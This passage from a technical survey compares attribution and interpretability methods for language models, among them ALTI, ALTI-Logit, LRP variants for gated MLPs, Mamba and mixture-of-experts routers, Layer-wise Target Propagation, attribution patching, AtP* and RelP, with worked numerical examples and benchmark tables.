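Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept rollout's multiplication of layers but replaced the attention weights. Their method, ALTI, starts from the output $y_i$ of the whole attention block, including the residual connection and LayerNorm. With the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor held constant, this output is a sum of one vector $T_i(x_j)$ per token, plus a bias. ALTI scores each token by how close its vector is to the output:

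$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute entries. The matrices of these scores, $C^l$, then replace rollout's matrices:

$$R = C^L\, C^{L-1}\cdots C^1$$

A token with a near-zero vector gets a score near zero, so this corrects the opening example.

Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for using distance instead of length. Length ignores direction, and a few unusually large entries can dominate it. Suppose two tokens add 3 and −1 to a one-number output of 2. Their lengths are 3 and 1, so length gives the second token a quarter of the credit even though it reduced the output. ALTI gives the first token all the credit and the second none, but it can't assign the second token its contribution of −1. The formula can also fail when contributions strongly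 cancel. With contributions of 5 and −3, both distances are larger than the output, so both numerators are zero and the scores can't be normalized.

The next table shows ALTI's comprehensiveness on BERT, measured as the average drop in the predicted class's probability, so higher is better. Globenc is a related method that combines norm-based scores with rollout.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb agreement |
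|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Globenc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.284 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Most of the gain comes from the distance measure. Ferrando and colleagues got 0.134 on SST-2 when they multiplied norm-based scores through the layers, and 0.300 with a version of ALTI that also used Euclidean length but measured distance to the output. The IG scores in the table are lengths of attribution vectors, which discard the sign. The comparison doesn't include any form of LRP.

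ALTI stops at the last layer's vectors and leaves out the classifier that follows, so its scores are the same for the positive and negative classes.

### ALTI-Logit and the 2025 comparison

ALTI-Logit removes this limitation by dividing up the logit, the model's raw score for one particular next word. The residual connections make the final vector a sum of what every attention block and MLP added to it, so the logit is also a sum. The method traces the attention blocks' contributions back to the input tokens:

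$$R_t = \sum_l \sum_j d_j^{\,l}\, M_{jt}^{\,l}$$

Here $d_j^{\,l}$ is the amount, positive or negative, that position $j$ adds to the logit through attention in layer $l$. The share of input token $t$ in that position's vector is $M_{jt}^{\,l}$, computed by multiplying ALTI's matrices for the earlier layers. The MLPs' contributions stay at the last position. The token scores and the MLPs' contributions add up to the logit, apart from biases.

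*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) reported that ALTI-Logit matched linguistic evidence better than gradient and erasure methods, especially when the evidence was far from the predicted word. Arras and colleagues later found that this test had mistakenly treated the first subject in a sentence as the correct one, even when the verb belonged to another. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank (1 if the correct subject always ranks first, 0.5 if it always ranks second) from about 0.60 to 0.81 on GPT-2 small.

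In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with both LRP methods on their corrected verb-agreement data. They adapted ALTI-Logit to Llama but not to BERT, because BERT applies LayerNorm after each block, which would have required redesigning the method substantially. As in the earlier CP-LRP results, the table shows how often the subject was among the top two tokens, counting only correct predictions.

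| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | not tested | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| BERT large | not tested | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 86.7% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 88.5% | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0% | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.4% | 74.7% | 88.5% |

ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, usually by wide margins. But CP-LRP was slightly ahead of ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models when measured by the share of positive relevance that fell on the subject. All three methods did worse than random scores on another measure, which required every word except the subject to score zero or less. Arras and colleagues conclude that this requirement is unsuitable.

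ALTI-Logit may do worse on Llama because it gives a high score to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which then takes one of the two places in the test. In the heatmaps Arras and colleagues show for five Llama 3.2 1B examples, both this token and the subject score high. ALTI's distance measure should give little credit to a sink with a small value, but multiplying the matrices can still build up credit on the first token, as it does in rollout. One way to test this explanation would be to normalize for the number of tokens each position can attend to, as Abnar and Zuidema recommend for rollout.

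## Gated MLPs and gated state-space layers

Rollout and ALTI follow tokens through the attention blocks but not through the MLPs. Gradient methods and LRP pass through both, and in most recent language models the MLP contains a product. As Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) note in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, these models use SwiGLU, the gated MLP whose gate function is SiLU. Each hidden unit, or neuron, computes

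$$y = \mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,u, \qquad z = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$$

where $x$ is the normalized vector at one position. The neuron then adds $y$ times a fixed vector to the model's main vector.

The names "gate" and "signal" fit this product badly. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, the neuron multiplies three numbers:

$$y = \sigma(z)\cdot z\cdot u$$

Only $\sigma(z)$ behaves like an LSTM gate, because it stays between 0 and 1. The other two factors, $z$ and $u$, are linear functions of the same vector and can have any size and either sign. When $z$ is large and positive, $\sigma(z)$ is close to 1 and the output is close to $zu$. If $u$ is also large and positive, exchanging the two weight vectors would barely change the output, so there is little reason to call one branch the signal. The branches differ when $z$ is strongly negative. The output is then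 close to zero unless $u$ is very large, whereas a strongly negative $u$ does not push the output toward zero.

### One neuron in numbers

Let the gate input be $z = 2$ and the up value be $u = 3$. Then $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) \approx 1.76$, and the output is $1.76 \cdot 3 \approx 5.28$. The slope of SiLU at 2 is about 1.09, so Gradient × Input assigns $2 \cdot 1.09 \cdot 3 \approx 6.54$ to the gate branch and $3 \cdot 1.76 \approx 5.28$ to the up branch.

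| Method | Gate branch | Up branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| Leave-one-out | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |
| IG, baseline zero | 2.94 | 2.34 | 5.28 |
| Identity rule, then equal split | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Gate branch held constant | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |

The fourth row treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant, which is the identity rule for SiLU, and then splits the credit for the remaining product $zu$ equally between $z$ and $u$. IG gives the gate branch slightly more than half because SiLU curves upwards between 0 and 2.

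Gradient × Input assigns 2.24 times the output here, not exactly twice, because SiLU is not linear. For any $z$ other than zero, its total is

$$\big(2 + z\,(1 - \sigma(z))\big)\, y$$

The multiplier never rises above about 2.28, but it falls without limit as $z$ becomes more negative. At $z \approx -1.28$, SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 and its slope is zero. With $u = 3$, the output is −0.84. Gradient × Input assigns zero to the gate branch, although that branch scales the output and makes it negative, and the total happens to be correct. At $z = -5$, with $u$ still 3, the output is −0.10, but the gate branch receives +0.40 and the total is +0.30, which has the wrong sign.

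The choice between the last two rows of the table affects the words' scores only if the branches depend on different information. This can happen because, by the middle of a network, the vector at one position contains contributions from many words. Suppose word A supplies all of $z$ and word B all of $u$. Removing either word would reduce the output to zero, but holding the gate branch constant gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 5.28. An equal split gives each word 2.64. If each word supplied half of $z$ and half of $u$, both rules would give each word 2.64.

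### Mamba

Mamba is a network architecture that replaces attention with a state-space layer. Like an LSTM, this layer reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a state $h_t$ forward:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In older state-space models the three matrices were fixed after training. Mamba computes them from the current input, so the layer can keep some inputs and discard others. $\bar A_t$ acts like a forget gate, $\bar B_t$ like an input gate and $C_t$ like an output gate. Substituting each step into the next gives

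$$y_t = \sum_{k \le t} C_t\, \bar A_t \bar A_{t-1} \cdots \bar A_{k+1}\, \bar B_k\, x_k$$

Each Mamba block then multiplies $y_t$ by a SiLU gate computed from the same position. A block therefore contains one product much like those in an LSTM and another much like the one in a gated MLP.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, treat these products differently. They started from Gradient × Input, worked out where it fails to conserve relevance, and repaired three components:

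- In SiLU functions, they hold $\sigma(z)$ constant.
- In the state-space layer, they hold $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ constant, so all the relevance goes to the state and the input. This treats the layer as an ordinary state-space model whose matrices happen to have these values.
- At the block's gate, Gradient × Input doubles the relevance, so they give half to each branch.

They implement the last rule by replacing the product $z_A z_B$ with

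$$0.5\, z_A z_B + 0.5\, [z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}$$

where the brackets mark a detached value. The output stays the same and the gradient is half as large. They also hold the divisor constant in RMSNorm, as Ali and colleagues do.

This combination avoids the problem that made the equal-split rule fail on LSTMs, where the rule halved the relevance at every step back through the sequence. MambaLRP halves the relevance once per block, however far back in the sequence it is propagated. Within the state-space layer, relevance fades only as fast as the matrices $\bar A_t$ shrink the old state.

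The drawback is the same as for signal-take-all in LSTMs. Suppose the state holds 4, and a full stop sets $\bar A_t$ to 0.1 and adds nothing to the state. The state falls to 0.4, but the full stop receives no relevance for removing 3.6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on Mamba language models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on Vim-S, a version of Mamba for images. The scores below are $\Delta A$ from deletion tests, so higher is better. In the biographies task, the model predicts a person's medical occupation.

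| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-2.8B | Biographies, Mamba-2.8B | Images, Vim-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Rollout | 0.45 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| LRP with only the normalization repair | 0.82 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

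The two rollout methods treat the factor in front of each $x_k$ in the sum above as an attention weight. For the language models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own versions of both because no code was available. MambaLRP had the highest score on all four text datasets and on the images, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

Their ablations show how much each repair contributes. The results for film reviews come from Mamba-130M.

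| Version | Film reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| Without the gate repair | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Gate branch held constant instead of halving | 1.58 | 3.59 |
| Without the state-space repair | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The state-space repair matters by far the most. Without it, the image scores are close to random. The SiLU repair matters little, as Mehri and colleagues also found for vision transformers.

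Holding the block's gate branch constant restores the correct total relevance but, surprisingly, ranks the inputs worse than leaving the relevance doubled. The equal split and the doubled version both let relevance through the gate branch, which seems to help the ranking more than a correct total does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test holding the state-space output constant instead, because that branch carries the information from earlier positions.

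The repairs produce most of the gain on images, rather than the rule for linear layers. The gamma rule, which made a large difference in vision transformers, adds little in Vim-S. Using it for the convolutions raised the score only from 4.68 to 4.72, and also using it in the linear layers lowered the score to 4.20.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then used the method to examine how far back in a text Mamba uses information. They gave Mamba-130M 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, generated ten more tokens for each, and recorded the positions of the ten most relevant tokens for each prediction. Most were near the end of the text, but others were spread throughout it. In one example, the model generated 1972 as an album's release year, and earlier dates in the text received high relevance. Because the method holds $\bar A_t$ constant, these scores describe what the state retained from distant words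 but don't identify which words in between caused the state to retain it.

They expect the same rules to work for other networks with multiplicative gates, such as the recurrent language model RWKV and the hierarchically gated recurrent network, but they tested the rules only on Mamba.

### Mixtral's experts and router

Mixtral 8x7b adds another product around the gated MLP. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token:

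$$\mathrm{output}(x) = \sum_i r_i(x)\, E_i(x), \qquad r(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_r x)\big)$$

$E_i$ is an expert and $r_i$ is the weight the router assigns to it. Each expert contains a SwiGLU product, and $r_i$ multiplies the expert's whole output.

Achtibat and colleagues tested attribution methods on Mixtral with the same question-answering task as on Flan-T5, in which a method succeeds if its highest-scoring token is part of the answer. AttnLRP succeeded 96% of the time and CP-LRP only 50%, below even Gradient × Input at 56%. Ali and colleagues had not proposed rules for gated MLPs or routers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by analogy, holding the SiLU branch and the router's weights constant and passing relevance only through the other factor. The 50% therefore comes from applying signal-take-all to three kinds of product at once.

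They then replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's one kind of layer at a time. As before, an overlap of 1 is a perfect match.

| Rules | Top token in the answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 50% | 0.40 |
| AttnLRP's rules for attention | 70% | 0.53 |
| Also for gated experts | 78% | 0.57 |
| Also for the router | 96% | 0.72 |

Of the 46 points between the two methods, 20 come from attention, 8 from the gated experts and 18 from routing. This division depends on the order in which the rules were replaced. If the rules interact, adding the router's rule first could give routing a larger or smaller share, just as the credit for a product depends on which factor changes first.

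Suppose a router selects two experts, which output 6 and 2, and applies a softmax to their scores of 1.10 and 0 to get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The layer outputs $4.5 + 0.5 = 5$. If the weights are held constant, the experts receive all 5 units of relevance. AttnLRP instead assigns 2.5 to the experts and 2.5 to the weights. The softmax rule then passes 0.41 of the weights' share to the first expert's router score and absorbs the remaining 2.09.

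As in the BERT experiments, the improvement could come from crediting whatever made the router choose these experts, or from passing less relevance through the expert layer (2.91 instead of 5), which makes other routes count for more.

High accuracy for the top token doesn't guarantee that the rest of the heatmap is right. AtMan reduces the attention paid to one token at a time and measures the effect. It found the answer less often than AttnLRP (86%) but had better overlap, at 0.83.

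### How much credit the gate branch should get

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) allows the gate's share to be varied continuously. It starts with the vector $t$ whose dot product with the model's final vector gives the predicted token's score, and passes $t$ backward through the network. A component's attribution is the dot product of its output with the version of $t$ that reaches it. After one backward pass, LTP can compute attributions for any number of tokens, attention heads or neurons with little extra computation.

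For a SwiGLU neuron, let $\lambda$ be the dot product of its output vector with $t$, so that the neuron contributes $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,u\,\lambda$ to the token's score. Jantsch and colleagues derive two ways to pass $t$ back to the neuron's input. Apart from the constant normalization factors, they are

$$g_{\text{up}} = \mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,\lambda\, w_{\text{up}}, \qquad g_{\text{gate}} = \frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(z)}{z}\,u\,\lambda\, w_{\text{gate}}$$

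The up path holds the gate branch constant. The gate path holds $u$ constant and replaces SiLU with a straight line through the origin. (The formula in the main text of *Layer-wise Target Propagation* omits $u$, but the derivation in its appendix includes it.) Either path alone accounts for the neuron's entire contribution. With $z = 2$, $u = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, each path gives 5.28. LTP multiplies the paths by weights that add to 1. With the default weights of one half, each path gives 2.64.

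These defaults reproduce the equal split, including in attention. LTP gives a weight of one half to the value path and a quarter each to the query and key paths, uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, and holds RMSNorm's divisor constant. These rules are the same as AttnLRP's apart from the small constant $\varepsilon$, but LTP derives them differently.

Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Their score combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and higher is better. The tasks were completing factual statements, answering questions about a passage and classifying film reviews.

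| Method | Facts | Questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient × Input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention weights, mean | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

LTP did best on all three tasks, but plain attention weights came close on questions, where the answer is usually a single phrase in the passage. LTP's lead was much larger on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. LTP did not lead with every model, however. On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, mean attention scored 31.9 and LTP scored 26.3. On facts with Qwen3 4B, DePass, a method that sends each token's contribution forward through a frozen network, scored 20.5 and LTP scored 15.8.

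The comparison does not include any form of LRP. LTP's default rules match AttnLRP's, so the results are further evidence that these rules outperform gradients and attention weights on SwiGLU models, but not that LTP improves on AttnLRP.

The experiments on the gate's share are more informative. Jantsch and colleagues kept LTP's attention weights at their defaults and changed only how credit is divided inside the MLPs. One test ranks the words of film reviews, and the other ranks attention heads and neurons on indirect object identification. In that task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

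| Credit to the gate branch | Film reviews, words | Indirect object, components |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (gate held constant) | 26.2 | 45.0 |
| 50% (equal split) | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| 80% | 38.1 | 148.6 |
| 100% | 32.4 | 144.4 |

(Scores can exceed 100 because keeping only the best components can make the answer more likely than it is in the full model.)

Holding the gate constant, which gives it no share of the attribution, was the worst choice on both tests, and even giving the gate everything scored better. This reverses the LSTM results, where signal-take-all beat every other product rule. On the word test, the best share for the gate was 60%, but it scored only 0.6 points more than an equal split. On the component test, the best share was 90%, which scored 153.4.

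The advantage of a large gate share for components may be specific to this task. Jantsch and colleagues also found that a balanced weighting of all paths worked best for words but not for components, and they suggest adapting the weights to the task.

LTP was also compared with activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 sentences of the indirect object task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mostly because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order meant little.

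LTP, like AttnLRP, loses relevance in the softmax. Jantsch and colleagues report a loss of about 2.3% per layer, but at the input, the normalized gap between the sum of the scores and the model's output averaged 0.73. For Gradient × Input, the average gap was 1.01, roughly what a method would get if its scores always summed to zero.

### Freezing the gate on the way forward

Holding the gate constant also helps trace a contribution forward. With $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ fixed, the neuron's output is linear in $x$, so it splits into one part for each attention head or word that contributed to $x$.

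In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) use this to study how a model recalls facts. They trained a linear classifier to recognize which relation a model was about to complete, such as "child of" or "crosses", from the model's activations just before it named the second entity. The classifier chose between five relations after seeing five examples of each. They tried activations from the attention block, both directly and after passing them through the gated MLP with the gates and normalization factors frozen at their values from the full run. The table shows the accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B.

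| Input to the classifier | After attention | After the gated MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 86.8% | 85.9% |
| Each head's contribution separately | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| First entity's contribution, heads summed | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| First entity's contribution, heads separate | 64.6% | 71.6% |

The separate head contributions worked best, and passing them through the MLP didn't help, so Popovič and Färber used the attention version for the rest of their work. But for the first entity's contribution alone, passing it through the MLP raised accuracy by 6 or 7 points.

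The frozen gates may explain this gain. The model computes them from the whole vector, which includes information from the rest of the sentence. When the first entity's contribution passes through the MLP, thousands of gate values multiply it, and the classifier can pick up information about other words from the resulting pattern. Popovič and Färber did not test this explanation. The same mixing occurs in attribution, because holding a gate constant keeps its effect in the scores and credits that effect to whatever supplied the signal.

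### Rules for single operations

Rules written separately for each type of layer can leave out a product. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, use LRP to decide which weights of Llama 3.2 3B to protect when they train it on a new task. Their formulas describe its MLP as two linear layers with an activation function in between, although Llama models use SwiGLU. The formulas omit the up branch, so they don't specify how to divide the relevance of the gated product. To score the weights, Liu, Wan and colleagues do apply an equal split to the product in each linear layer, giving half the relevance to the weights and half to the activations.

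Lee and Millan Arias designed their operation-by-operation software, DynamicLRP, to avoid such gaps. Deep learning software records every basic operation of a forward pass in a graph so that it can compute gradients. DynamicLRP goes through this graph backward. The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of $a + b$ doesn't depend on $a$ or $b$, so the graph doesn't store them for this operation, but LRP needs both values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones this step, continues until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$, and then divides the relevance.

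With rules for 47 types of operation, it covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks. It covered every operation in small versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and all but 24 in Mamba-130M, which only split an array into parts.

Having a rule for an operation does not guarantee that the rule suits the operation's role in the network. A basic multiplication looks the same in a SwiGLU neuron, a state-space step and RMSNorm. MambaLRP uses two rules for products within a single block, and its ablations suggest that both choices matter.

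A uniform rule could misattribute relevance in RMSNorm. Suppose RMSNorm divides the activations 3 and 1 by their root mean square, 2.24, and we want to explain the first result, 1.34. Holding the divisor constant gives all the relevance to the 3. An equal split would send half of it, 0.67, to the scaling factor and from there back to both activations in proportion to their squares. The activation of 1 would then receive +0.07, even though setting it to zero would raise the result from 1.34 to 1.41.

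Lee and Millan Arias tested the accuracy of DynamicLRP's scores on two image classifiers and two older language models, RoBERTa and Flan-T5. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's deletion score of 1.46 with a setup that sends relevance only through the values and skips the softmax. On Flan-T5-large, the token with the highest score was part of the correct answer 95% of the time. For Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mamba, they report only the number of operations DynamicLRP covers.

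## Estimating the effect of replacing internal components

Activation patching measures a component's causal effect, but each component requires a separate run of the network. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron once per token, which gives 2.7 billion neurons to patch for one 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects together. It needs one forward pass on the original input, one on the patch input that supplies the replacement values, and one backward pass. If a component's activation is $n$ in the original run and $n'$ in the patch run, its estimated effect on the output $f$ is

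$$\hat\Delta(n) = (n' - n)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{original}}$$

This is Gradient × Input with the change in the activation in place of the activation. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly as the activation moves from $n$ to $n'$.

### Products and saturated attention

In the earlier example, a gate of 3 multiplies a signal of 4. If the patch run has a gate of 1 and a signal of 2, attribution patching exactly predicts the change from replacing only one factor, which is −8 for the gate or −6 for the signal.

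Patching an earlier component that feeds both branches of a gated MLP changes both factors. If they change from 3 and 4 to 1 and 2, their product falls by 10. The first-order estimate is −14 because it leaves out the joint change, (−2) × (−2) = +4. In the opposite direction, the estimate is +6 and the true change is +10.

Saturated attention causes larger errors. In the earlier two-token head with values of 2 and 0 and scores of 5 and 0, a replacement query that makes both scores zero changes the output by −0.99. The softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the estimate is only −0.07. If the scores instead start equal and change to 5 and 0, the estimate is 2.5 and the true change is 0.99.

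The size of such errors varies between models. In π0.5, a model that controls robots, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.089 between attribution patching and activation patching. For one type of altered instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

### The repairs in AtP\*

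Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Many of the important components that it ranked too low were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the replacement query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. For a query, the estimate is

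$$\hat\Delta(q) = \sum_j \big(a'_j - a_j\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a'_j$ are the recomputed weights. In the example, the first weight falls by 0.493 and its gradient is 2, so the estimate is −0.99, which is correct. In a full network, some error remains because the later layers are not linear. The repair costs less than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

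AtP\* also addresses effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total is only 0.1. GradDrop, the second part of AtP\*, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocks the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates.

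If this model has 12 layers, blocking the later layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten passes gives 0.1, for a sum of 11. GradDrop divides this sum by 11 instead of 12, to make up for the pass that blocks the component, and gets 1.0. The component no longer looks negligible, though the exact match with the true effect is a coincidence.

Cancellation depends on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts makes GradDrop less useful. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

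They judged each method by how much computation it takes to find the largest true effects, assuming the experimenter checks the top candidates with activation patching. A component ranked too high then adds one unnecessary run, but one ranked too low may never be found. These tests provide little evidence about whether the estimated sizes are right.

### Errors from later layers

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the sizes. They write the error as

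$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}, \qquad \delta = n' - n$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. For the product above, the first term is exactly the missing +4 and the remainder is zero. Computing this term takes one additional backward pass. It helps less with the saturated head, where it moves the estimate only from −0.07 to −0.23, because the curvature at the starting point is also small. Splitting the replacement into several steps and correcting each one reduces this problem.

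Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that most of the error comes from the layers after the component, which repairs like those in AtP\* don't fully address. But they did not test AtP\* or RelP.

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. GIM, Edin and colleagues' method, halves gradients at products.

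| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | IG, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow | 71.4 |

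Five corrections usually work well, but they barely help with facts. On Pythia-410M, where the replacements are large, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error.

GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, partly because it estimates the effect of changing several attention scores together, which need not match the effect of replacing one component. If two tokens have the same value and share a head's attention, lowering one token's score doesn't change the head's output, because the other token gains the weight it loses. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. GIM uses a flatter softmax in the backward pass to account for it.

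### RelP

*RelP* keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. LRP relevance is an activation times a coefficient $\rho$, and RelP multiplies the same coefficient by the change in the activation:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}}(n) = (n' - n)\cdot\rho(n)$$

It needs the same three passes as attribution patching. The table lists the rule for each kind of layer and the models the researchers used it on.

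| Layer | Rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm and RMSNorm | Hold the divisor constant | All eight |
| GELU and SiLU | Write as input times gate and hold the gate constant | All eight |
| Linear | Use the ordinary gradient | All eight |
| Product in a gated MLP | Split equally | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant | None |

A small example shows why the normalization rule can improve the estimate. Suppose RMSNorm receives the activations 1 and 0, and the patch run replaces them with 0 and 1. The first normalized activation falls from 1.41 to 0. Attribution patching predicts no change, because increasing the first activation from its original value raises the divisor in proportion, so the gradient is zero. Holding the divisor constant gives an estimate of −1.41, which is exact because both pairs have the same root mean square. Nanda also recommended freezing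 the divisor, because replacement activations often have a similar length but point in a different direction.

The main test used 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, with the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. The table shows the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Main vector |
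|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
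| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

The improvement is largest for MLP outputs. For attention outputs, attribution patching was already accurate in most models, and RelP did slightly worse on GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, so the rise from 0.006 to 0.956 must come from the rules for normalization and activation functions.

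The three models with gated MLPs also improved, but the researchers didn't test them without the equal split, so the split's contribution is unknown. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would still be perfect if a rule made every estimate half the correct size. Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, had the lowest correlations with RelP.

In a second test, the researchers looked for small sets of features that produce subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The researchers kept the highest-scoring features, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. RelP's feature sets preserved about as much of this preference as those from IG with ten steps, and RelP needed much less computation.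 When the researchers selected neurons instead, RelP did somewhat better than IG. Pythia has no gated MLPs, so this test doesn't involve the equal split either.

### Why RelP gives up conservation

LRP chooses its coefficients so that the relevance of a layer's activations adds up to the output, $\sum_i n_i\rho_i = f$. Multiplying the coefficients by activation differences changes the total to

$$\sum_i (n'_i - n_i)\,\rho_i = \sum_i n'_i\,\rho_i - f$$

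This estimate equals the true change, $f' - f$, only if the same coefficients also reproduce $f'$, the output of the patch run. They do in a linear network, but in a product each factor's coefficient depends on the other factor, and RelP computes it from the original run.

The next table applies each method to the product of 3 and 4, where replacing both factors causes a change of −10.

| Method | Gate | Signal | Sum |
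|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, one factor at a time | −8 | −6 | −14 |
| Attribution patching | −8 | −6 | −14 |
| LRP coefficients, equal split | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| LRP coefficients, gate held constant | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| IG between the two runs | −6 | −4 | −10 |

Attribution patching gives the correct effect for each single replacement, and IG gives the correct total. The equal split gives neither here, and no pair of scores can give both.

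The best rule therefore depends on which component the experimenter replaces. If it is only the gate or only the signal, the ordinary gradient through the product is exact, and halving it gives half the true effect. An attention head in an earlier layer can affect both branches, so its estimated effect through this product is the sum of the estimates for the two branches. In that case, the equal split is off by 3 and the ordinary gradient by 4, though the gradient would be more accurate for small changes.

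### Ranking components on a shared benchmark

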